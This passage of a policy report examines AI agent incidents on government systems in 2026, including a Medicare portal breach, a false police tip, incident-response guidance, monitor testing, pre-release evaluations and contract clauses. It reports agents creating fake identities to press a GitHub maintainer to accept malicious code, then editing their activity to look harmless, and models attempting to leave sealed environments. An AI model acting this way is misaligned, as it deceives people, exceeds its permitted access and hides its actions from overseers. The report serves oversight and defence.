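Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends outside monitoring tools to check that models don't use tools or privileges they shouldn't have. For a research agent, one obvious sign of unexpected activity would be a list of files from a stranger's server.

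Practice 4 is to test and protect the monitors. A lack of alerts can mean either that nothing has happened or that the monitor is broken. A developer could tell which by planting a record of a known break-in and checking whether the monitor sends an alert. The monitor also has to be inaccessible to the agent, which might otherwise switch it off.

Most of these monitors are AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on them because there is so much data, Johnson reports. The guidance cautions against relying on them alone, but people can't review everything themselves. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, which would take one person more than 900 years to read at one a minute without sleeping. People can test the monitors, read a sample of what they mark as harmless, and decide what to do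 when an alert comes in.

Those decisions matter as much as the alert. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a test after an alarm. Clear criteria and a drill might have helped more than a better monitor.

### Keeping records and stopping the agent

Practice 5 is to collect, keep and analyse evidence. Hoefer reports that this includes reconstructing what the agents did, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. Protected logs make a developer's account more credible to an agency that has no transcript of its own.

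In a readiness checklist, SANS, which trains security professionals, similarly asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or only say that they had found no evidence of it. Many of the official statements in 2026 reported only a lack of evidence.

Records also have to be kept until someone looks for them. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January intrusion, so a year seems a sensible minimum for both developers and agencies.

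Practice 6 is to limit the damage and shut down the unwanted activity. Johnson says developers should have policies on when to take a model or test offline. Practice 7 is to check and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume. Once staff have told them the risks, senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. OpenAI's leaders could hardly have made an informed decision in early July, before they understood the agents' message board.

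### Telling other people

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that the guidance sets up channels for sharing information with NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents. The channels also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

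Notifying the government separately is useful even when the affected party is a government agency, because the agency may be slow to tell national officials, as Services Australia was. Public reports let other agencies that use the same software check for the same weakness.

Hoefer argues that these records would also be useful long after the response to an incident. Insurers could see which controls reduce risk, testers could look for behaviour that has occurred before, and courts could better distinguish a foreseeable failure from a new one.

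### The Medicare breach under the guidance

The guidance did not exist in June, so nobody could have followed it then. It was not written for Services Australia, but an agency can adapt most of the practices to its own systems. What follows assumes that Services Australia had done so before 19 June.

| Stage | What the agency would have had | What it would still not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | A portal with access only to the files it needed, and a rehearsed plan for a break-in | That an agent was about to visit |
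| Detect | An alert when the portal began listing files | That the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was |
| Respond | Protected logs of the commands, and authority to take the portal offline | Why the agent wanted the files, and what OpenAI still held |
| Recover | A repaired and retested portal | Whether the same developer's agents had reached other agencies |
| Report | An early report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | What OpenAI's transcript contained |

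Detection would have made the biggest difference. If the alert had worked, staff could have closed the flaw in June instead of September. They would probably have mistaken the intruder for an ordinary hacker, but the repair would have been the same.

If the alert had failed or staff had dismissed it, Services Australia would have depended on OpenAI's email of 10 September. The agency already had a channel for outside reports, which it checked once a day, so clear criteria for escalating them would have helped more than a channel alone. If it had decided beforehand to treat any report of commands running on its server as an intrusion, the staff who opened the email on Friday afternoon could have called senior officials that day.

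Good logs would also have let the agency check OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. The agency might have needed a record from the server itself, since an ordinary web log records requests and may not show which files a program opened in response.

OpenAI would have had to follow the reporting practices to shorten the 29 days between its internal record and its email. Services Australia could not have shortened that delay through any preparation of its own.

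OpenAI might also have prevented the breach by following practice 1, though a list of approved websites may not have been enough. The model's task was to find Australian health spending figures, and a Medicare statistics site is the kind of site a developer would approve for that. The list would have been better at blocking the outside browsing services that OpenAI's agents used elsewhere. The monitored gateway would have been more likely to stop the breach at the portal, provided it checked what the agent sent as well as where it sent it.

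### The police tip under the guidance

The practices would have done much less for the Philadelphia police. Monitoring the department's unsolved murders website, protecting its logs and rehearsing a response would not have flagged a short anonymous tip sent through a form that was working properly. The logs would have recorded when the tip arrived and probably a network address, but not that an AI model had made it up.

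The police would therefore still have learned the truth from Anthropic on 7 October. Preparation would then have helped them find the tip quickly, check whether anyone had acted on it, and ask Anthropic whether its models had sent others. They did at least the first two without the guidance.

The developer's controls would have mattered more. A strict list of approved sites would have ruled out giving Claude randomly selected web pages.

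It is also debatable whether the false tip meets the definition of a control incident. The better reading is that it does, because nobody had directed Claude to send the police false evidence, and the agencies' own examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders. But Anthropic had told Claude to invent tasks and carry them out, so a company lawyer could argue that the action was not "uninstructed". A developer that accepted this argument could decide that the reporting practices did not apply. The agencies could prevent this by stating that a general instruction to act does not authorise every action an agent chooses.

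### No duty to adopt it

The guidance is voluntary, even for federal agencies, because CISA published it as advice rather than as one of its binding directives. The NSA "strongly" encourages, but does not require, all organisations that use SI to adopt the practices. It describes the guidance as particularly crucial for those who protect National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive military and intelligence networks.

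The guidance's voluntary status is hard to reconcile with the White House's position. A week before the guidance came out, the leaders of the SI Force had told developers that notification was "not optional". The guidance then listed notifying the government ninth among its voluntary practices, which a developer could cite to justify a delay.

Some of the missing advice for affected agencies may come later. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cyber incidents, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but its November bulletin gives no date. The list leaves out the owners of systems that an outside agent reaches. The update would be a good place to add them, because SP 800-61 is already meant for organisations that suffer incidents.

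Agencies can use CISA's August guidance on logs. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) says CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack.

### What critics and practitioners say

The sharpest criticism comes from Parnes (2026), who says in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is a fair complaint about whom the guidance addresses, but it is less fair to the technical controls, which would protect outsiders better than any response plan if developers adopted them.

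Johnson reports that other critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to check them, and should use established security and incident response firms. Those firms know more about investigating break-ins. But Anthropic found its January intrusion while compiling transcripts for METR, so the small organisations have been of some use. A serious case probably needs both kinds of expertise.

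Hengesbaugh (2026), who heads the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have well-tested plans for ransomware and stolen passwords, but few have updated them for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh recommends an earlier framework from the Coalition for Secure AI as a starting point.

The SANS checklist includes a question that is missing from the federal guidance for agencies: if a vendor's internal test breaches your systems, does your plan cover whom to call, what to request and what you owe your customers? An agency should ask this about every major developer, including those it buys nothing from, because their agents can still reach its public website.

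### Japan's framework

CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand as partners. That advice is about adopting AI agents rather than responding to incidents. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has a closer equivalent to the October guidance, a framework called AI-IRS.

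AI-IRS starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", so organisations need to try to prevent them but also detect them and limit the damage. Japan AISI argues that existing frameworks, including NIST's SP 800-61, do not deal adequately with systems when people cannot observe their reasons for acting or control their abnormal behaviour. It proposes assessing AI systems on observability (whether people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it).

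The two documents have different readers. Japan AISI wrote for policymakers and for organisations that deploy and operate AI, including their senior managers and response teams. It says that AI-IRS is not a list of best practices. An official who wants to know what to do next would get more from the American document.

The Japanese framework gives more attention to the harm done by shutting down too much. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may have to suspend everything, and Japan AISI warns against this. Excessive shutdowns matter more to a government than to a developer. OpenAI can stop a training run with little effect on the public, but if an agency suspended an agent that processes benefit claims, people would be left waiting for money.

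AI-IRS would not have helped Services Australia much either, because it concerns AI systems that an organisation operates. The agency could not observe or control OpenAI's model. It could only monitor and disconnect its own server.

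## Government testing of AI models before release

Governments also test AI models before companies release them. If a test reveals that a model is prone to breaking into websites, its developer can still retrain it. CAISI runs these tests in the United States and UK AISI runs them in Britain, both under voluntary agreements with developers.

### What the institutes test, and who hears the results

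According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. These areas mostly concern capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tells it to try.

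CAISI signed its newest agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capabilities the released product would refuse to use. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

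Developers use the results to fix their products. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* covers such work with Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that NIST's work with OpenAI uncovered two previously unknown flaws in an OpenAI agent. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker.

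The public sees much less. The model assessments NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. A department that runs a public website can therefore use CAISI's publications to learn more about Chinese models than about the American models behind most of the known visits.

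### Thirty days before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework tests models' hacking capabilities. Officials met their 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

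The government has already gone beyond making requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal came before officials had finished the framework, so it is not evidence of how the framework works. But after the withdrawal, companies are unlikely to feel free to decline an invitation to testing.

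Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce the request, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government refused the request. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

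Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact hacking challenges could train a model to pass them, and detailed results could help attackers choose a model. But Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the framework's legal authority, which would hardly help an attacker. And state and foreign agencies, whose websites the same models visit, can't find out whether the tests cover a model's conduct on ordinary tasks or who would hear about a worrying result.

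The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for relying on trust in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. The order relies on classified benchmarks and on "trusted partners", a title with no established criteria. The Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, and NIST to publish criteria for the partners. This is a good compromise, because assessors with security clearances could check the tests without publishing them.

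CAISI's leadership is also unsettled. Its director, Chris Fall, left in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department said at the time that it expected to name a successor within weeks.

### UK AISI's August finding

On 4 August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had tried to deceive real people. Its *Incident Report* gives an unusually full account of a government evaluation, including the institute's own mistakes.

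UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, but had open internet access so they could download tools. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders.

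In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The change needed approval from one of the project's maintainers, so the agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used these to press one maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

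The attempted deception failed because the maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But the institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that the institute told CNN it had never before seen deception this severe "unprompted, in the real world".

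The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would get through nine runs without incident almost 40% of the time.

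Mistakes in the test contributed to the agents' overstepping. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI can't yet establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

Anthropic stressed that UK AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions", without safeguards or specific limits on internet use. This is relevant to the risk from the public product, but less reassuring about a developer's internal work. OpenAI's Medicare agent, for example, also had internet access and lacked the full safeguards of the company's products.

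UK AISI discovered the activity much faster than the developers discovered theirs, taking about three days at most, compared with up to 54 for the Medicare breach. The activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July a security alarm flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute told GitHub before it published its account a week later. However, the alarm came from general network security, and UK AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. A developer could add a similar alarm with little effort, since checking outgoing traffic doesn't require anyone to read transcripts.

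Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described the episode as the British government's institute accidentally attacking other companies. The attempts failed, but the description is otherwise fair. A government that tests models may therefore have to notify others of an incident it caused itself.

### What a release review would have caught

A review that starts 30 days before release can't cover a model that is never released. Several of the models that reached government systems were, or may have been, models that would never be released.

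| Incident | Model | Would a release review have covered the model? | What the model was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Internal OpenAI model | No, OpenAI never meant to release it | Looking up drug spending |
| US Department of Education | Agents that appear to be OpenAI's | Unclear, probably not | Looking up school statistics |
| Visa applications | A model Anthropic was testing | Unclear | Working through a practice form |
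| Philadelphia police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Possibly, before its release in October 2025 | Inventing and carrying out tasks on web pages |

Even when a review covers the right model, a hacking test measures the model's skill rather than how it will behave. Such a test would have shown that OpenAI's model could run commands on a badly protected server, but Services Australia needed to know whether the model would do so when someone asked about skin medicines. Sending the police tip took no hacking skill, so a model could fail every challenge on a cyber range and still send one.

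A hacking test can reveal such tendencies by accident, as UK AISI's did, which is a good reason for testers to review the steps an agent took even when they only meant to score whether it solved the challenge. UK AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in its evaluations.

Testing before release mostly doesn't cover attackers' agents, because attackers' copies of ARTEX mainly use models from DeepSeek, which is outside the American testing arrangements. CAISI can assess Chinese models once they are public, which helps defenders estimate what attackers can do but doesn't stop anyone from using the models.

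### Tests built from real incidents

A more promising approach is to take a known failure and test whether other models would repeat it. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository that programmers download from, while asserting in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated.

Anthropic rebuilt this situation as an exercise on a simulated internet, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. The exercise also included behaviour from UK AISI's test, such as deceiving people who review code. Another AI system, the auditor, simulated the environment and tried to get the model to misbehave. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. It reports rates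 out of 150 runs.

Two further scenarios tested whether models would try to escape a sealed environment during ordinary programming work and whether they would repeat a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the rebuilt incident | Attempt to leave the sealed environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (older) | 21% | 56% | 0% |
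| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt incident. They did not do better than Opus 4.6, although chance may explain part of that gap. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that each generation behaves better than the last.

Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor actively looks for misbehaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A model that attacks only simulated targets might be harmless on the real internet, but in the original incident Mythos 5 reasoned that the internet wasn't real despite plenty of evidence that it was. The danger depends on how often a model makes that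 mistake outside a test, which no simulation can measure directly.

Results also varied between scenarios. Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of runs in one scenario but never attacked in the Hugging Face scenario, possibly because under its instructions exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. A test that well-behaved models always pass can still be useful, since it may expose a badly behaved one. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs.

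Anthropic also replayed parts of another incident, in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, and changed what the model saw. When nothing was changed, the model then read from or attacked the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice from the system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, nearly all of it reading, and a firm prohibition in the model's instructions cut it to zero. Agencies could try the notice, because adding a plain warning to a server's responses takes little work. It would not stop every model, since Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

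Tests based on incidents check for failures that have already occurred, and Anthropic's earlier tests had missed this behaviour. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no permitted solution. It did have a faint warning when it trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the one trained without certain exercises in respecting limits did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more pleasant to use, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An outside tester with both sets of results and no product to sell might have given the small difference more weight.

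Anthropic's three scenarios all involve hacking exercises or programming, while the agents that reached government websites were mostly looking up facts or filling in forms. The company's training records contain a closer match. On practice websites, Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as entering made-up personal or financial details in application forms, on the grounds that the site was simulated. Anthropic published this on 9 September. Later that month it discovered that Claude had sent 20 visa applications to the real State Department.

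Excuses of this kind appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000. A test with 122 ordinary runs would have about a 3% chance of catching something so rare. Testers therefore need to recreate the conditions that make it likely, and the government incidents supply several:

- a statistics question that the published tables can't answer, next to a simulated portal with a weak reporting page
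- a practice form that fails to load while a copy of the real site stays within reach
- an instruction to make up tasks for a set of web pages, one of which collects tips for the police

In each case, the agent should stop and explain that it can't finish. CAISI or UK AISI could run all three tests without a classified laboratory, and developers could run them on internal models every week.

### Keeping a test from becoming an incident

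The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also covers how to secure the environments in which developers test models. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject. Under the guidance, testers should search their environments for ways an agent could leave something behind for later or communicate with other agents without permission. Before relying on the controls, they should have both people and AI systems try to defeat them, using AI systems only where an agent that oversteps could not harm critical systems.

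The agencies also want security teams to examine both the model and the software and networks around it. The error behind Anthropic's July break-ins was in those surrounding systems.

UK AISI found in July that government testers need the same advice. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, which its cyber ranges previously allowed by default. It is adding checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

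### METR's review of Anthropic

The non-profit METR does the kind of outside assessment that the guidance encourages, and its work goes beyond testing finished models. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than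 the public evidence suggested.

An agency could not have learned that last point by testing a released model. It is also the most useful point for agencies, because weak monitoring is why developers took months to discover what their agents had done on government websites. However, the review was about catastrophic risk, which could stay low even if agents often sent false police tips or breached statistics portals.

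Outside review of this kind depends on the company's consent. For a separate investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. These terms are generous, and a less cooperative developer could offer much narrower ones or none. UK AISI also plans to have METR review its own incident, so both reviews would depend on one small organisation.

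### Models that never leave the company

The Medicare breach is the clearest argument for extending government testing to internal models. The agent was already on the public internet, and Services Australia was as exposed to it as it would have been to a product on sale. UK AISI similarly warned after its own incident that capable agents in internal research can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models.

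Governments already do some testing of this sort. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. UK AISI also tries to defeat the monitors that companies use on their own agents, and CAISI has tested models before their release. Extending these arrangements would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds.

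The practical objection to testing internal models is that they keep changing. A released model is fairly stable, but a developer may produce a new version every few days during training, so test results may soon be out of date. CAISI's total of about 40 evaluations by May would not cover a single company's versions for long. If each version had to wait for approval, research would slow down, including safety research.

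Government testing can also create security risks. An unreleased model is valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and each additional place that holds a copy gives them another chance to steal it. Testing on the developer's computers would reduce this risk but make the testers more dependent on the company. Government tests can also go wrong, and running more of them would create more chances for an agent to reach an outsider.

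These objections apply strongly to testing every version of a model, but much less to inspecting the controls around it. An inspector who visited OpenAI in May could have asked which websites its research models could reach, what would trigger an alert, and who would read it. The answers would have revealed the gap that let an agent list files on a Medicare server without anyone noticing for weeks. This inspection doesn't require a copy of the model, and its findings remain useful for the next version.

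Governments could also change the trigger for a review from release to connection to the open internet. Risks that come from customers begin at release, but an agent can harm outsiders as soon as it has a live connection. Before connecting a new family of models, a developer would have to show that its limits and monitoring work, and government testers would run the incident-based tests on a sample of versions. Developers could avoid the review by keeping their models offline, which would give them a reason to build better practice websites.

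One inspection would not be enough, because the controls can fail later. Anthropic believed that its hacking tests had no internet access, and an inspector who read the instructions would have believed it too. The inspector would need to try opening an outside website from inside the test, then return unannounced and try again.

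## Security and reporting terms in government AI contracts

A government that buys AI can set conditions in the contract, such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a right to see records. In 2026 the US government wrote detailed terms of this kind for language models, which mostly protect the information that agencies give to the AI they buy. But none of the developers' agents known to have reached government websites in 2026 was working for the agency whose website it reached, so a contract that covers only purchased AI would not have applied to them.

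### The budget office's memoranda

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 governs how federal agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it.

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI that drives decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them. They must also provide for human intervention, offer affected people remedies or appeals, and stop or pause any system that falls short, according to the National Law Review.

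An agent that decides benefit claims would clearly count as high-impact, while one that looks up health statistics probably wouldn't. Yet OpenAI's agent was looking up health statistics when it broke into the Medicare portal. An agent's danger depends on its tools as well as the importance of its task, so an agency should test any agent that can reach outside systems.

As OMB's director, Vought (2025) set out the rules for buying AI in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. According to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), it replaced a Biden-era memorandum and includes a preference for American AI, duties to manage risk, and protections against systems that don't work with one another. Both memoranda instruct agencies, so a supplier only has to do what an agency writes into its contract. They largely leave details,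 such as how long to keep logs, to the agencies.

OMB later added to these rules with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require that language models follow principles of truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies also had to give staff a way to report answers that break those principles, but the memorandum did not create a channel for reporting an agent that hacks a website. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

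### Cloud authorisation

Agencies usually reach a commercial model through a cloud service, and FedRAMP is the federal programme that authorises such services. A provider goes through an independent security assessment and must then keep showing that its service is secure. FedRAMP's incident procedures have long given providers one hour to report a suspected or confirmed incident. The programme also requires security logs and can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

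These terms are strong, but they apply only within a defined boundary around the machines and software that deliver the service, so they do not cover a research model that a developer runs on other machines. The assessment also concentrates on whether an intruder could get into the service, whereas the Medicare portal needed protection from a model reaching out to other systems.

### GSA's clause, from draft to final

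The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government can use. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for language models. The law firm Alston & Bird says the clause is meant for government-wide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with agreed terms.

GSA published a draft of its AI acquisition policy in March and a much-revised one in June. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version appeared at the end of September and took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains that such a change lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it a permanent regulation.

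The clause isn't automatically part of older contracts. An official can add it to one, but GSA's rules call for "appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier should get something in return.

GSA's final AI contract clause expressly covers agentic systems, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had more detailed terms on incidents and logs. Those terms bind a supplier only if the final clause or an individual contract repeats them, so an agency should check the contract it signed.

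| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | A way for staff to oversee and intervene, but no limits on what an agent may do | Supplier helps with settings where compliance depends on them |
| Activity logs | A summary of the agent's steps; logs kept for 90 days after a security incident | A narrower definition of the output that the government owns |
| Testing | Government tests at any time; supplier makes a reasonable effort to allow at least 30 days to try a major new version, or 15 for a minor one, before it replaces the old one | Government may run automated assessments, including for safety |
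| Notice | 72 hours after discovering a confirmed or suspected incident | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause; seven days for some harmful changes to the model |
| Investigations | Daily updates and preserved forensic evidence | Supplier must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

The right to suspend became stronger because an agency no longer needs to cite a performance problem. An agency that finds its AI agent probing a third party's website can stop using the agent immediately and investigate afterwards.

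The March draft required suppliers to keep logs for only 90 days after an incident, so the logs could be deleted before anyone discovered it. The US Department of Education learned of the attempt on its statistics site after 100 days. The retention period should start when an incident is discovered, and suppliers should routinely keep logs for a year even when no incident is known. The draft also required suppliers to delete all government data, including logs, when a contract ended, which could destroy the only record of an incident nobody had yet noticed.

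Another term in the draft barred people at the supplier from reading government data unless they needed it to provide the service or respond to an incident. This protects confidential work, but developers usually find agent incidents by searching transcripts before they know an incident has occurred. A contract could let an automated tool search the transcripts and let people read only what it flags.

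An agency should also settle who owns the record of its agent's actions. The March draft counted logs and "any other output or action" as government data. The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information", and a supplier might argue that this exclusion covers the list of commands an agent ran. A sentence in the contract could give the agency ownership of that list.

### Australian and British terms

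Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that departments can copy into their contracts. The clauses cover AI that sellers use to deliver a service and AI that sellers supply. Departments can adapt them to add agent permissions, logging, acceptance tests, incident deadlines, help with investigations or a right to suspend, so how well the clauses protect a department depends on the wording it chooses.

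Britain's Procurement Policy Note 017 is guidance for central government on asking bidders about their use of AI to write bids or do the work. It mainly covers disclosure before a contract begins. It does not set permissions for AI agents or a deadline for reporting their actions, so a department has to cover both elsewhere in its contract, along with logs, testing, investigations and suspension.

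Neither instrument would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Both concern work for the government buyer, and OpenAI's agent was doing a training exercise.

### Why a clause about the purchased system would not apply

GSA's final clause would not have required OpenAI to report that one of its models had broken into the Medicare portal's server, even if the portal had belonged to a US federal agency that bought ChatGPT under the clause.

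The clause applies to a language model that the government is buying, when government data goes into or comes out of that model. The agency bought ChatGPT, not the experimental model that entered the portal. The files on the server belonged to the agency, but the June draft defined input data as material submitted by the government or created for it, and the agent took the files without the agency having submitted them to anyone.

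Wiley also reports that the clause stops applying when a contractor uses a model only in its own internal systems. OpenAI could reasonably have put its research model in that category. The 72-hour notice requirement covers violations of the clause, so an act outside the clause would not have triggered it.

Buying Claude Haiku 4.5 would not have helped the Philadelphia police either. The model was already on sale when it sent them a false murder tip, but the copy that sent the tip was working on an Anthropic exercise rather than for the police.

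The March draft might have done better, perhaps by accident. It required notice of "any confirmed or suspected incident" as defined in federal information security law, which doesn't limit the term to incidents involving AI the agency has bought. A government lawyer could have argued that this covered a break-in by any of the supplier's models, but the supplier would have replied that the whole clause was about AI used for the contract. An agency should be told about a break-in to its server without having to win that argument first.

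### A clause that would have applied

A workable clause has to attach the duty to the supplier rather than to the product. In plain words, it might read:

1. This clause covers every AI model that the supplier or a company it controls trains, tests or runs, whether or not the government has bought it and whether or not the public can use it.
2. The supplier must report if such a model enters a government system without permission, tries to, gets around a restriction on one, changes anything there, or sends it false information. Federal, state and local systems all count.
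3. The supplier must tell the affected body's security team and the national cyber agency within 24 hours of a successful entry, and within 72 hours in other cases. Time runs from when anyone at the supplier recognises what the model did. The supplier must not wait for its investigation to finish.
4. The supplier must keep records of its agents' activity on outside systems for at least a year. Once it has reported an act, it must keep the evidence until the government agrees to its deletion, answer investigators' questions, and give them the relevant transcript.
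5. At least once a month, the supplier must search those records for reportable acts, including forms its agents have submitted, and tell the government that it has done so.
6. If the supplier reports late, the government may deduct a fixed sum for each day. If the supplier conceals an act or refuses to help investigators, the government may suspend its services.
7. These duties continue for two years after the contract ends.

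The fifth term would have made the largest difference. A monthly search should have covered the record of the 19 June Medicare breach by about 19 July. With one day allowed for sending the notice, Services Australia would have heard by 20 July, more than seven weeks before it did. This assumes that OpenAI was selling to the Australian government on these terms and that the search found the breach. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an intrusion, so occasional checks by an auditor would be worthwhile.

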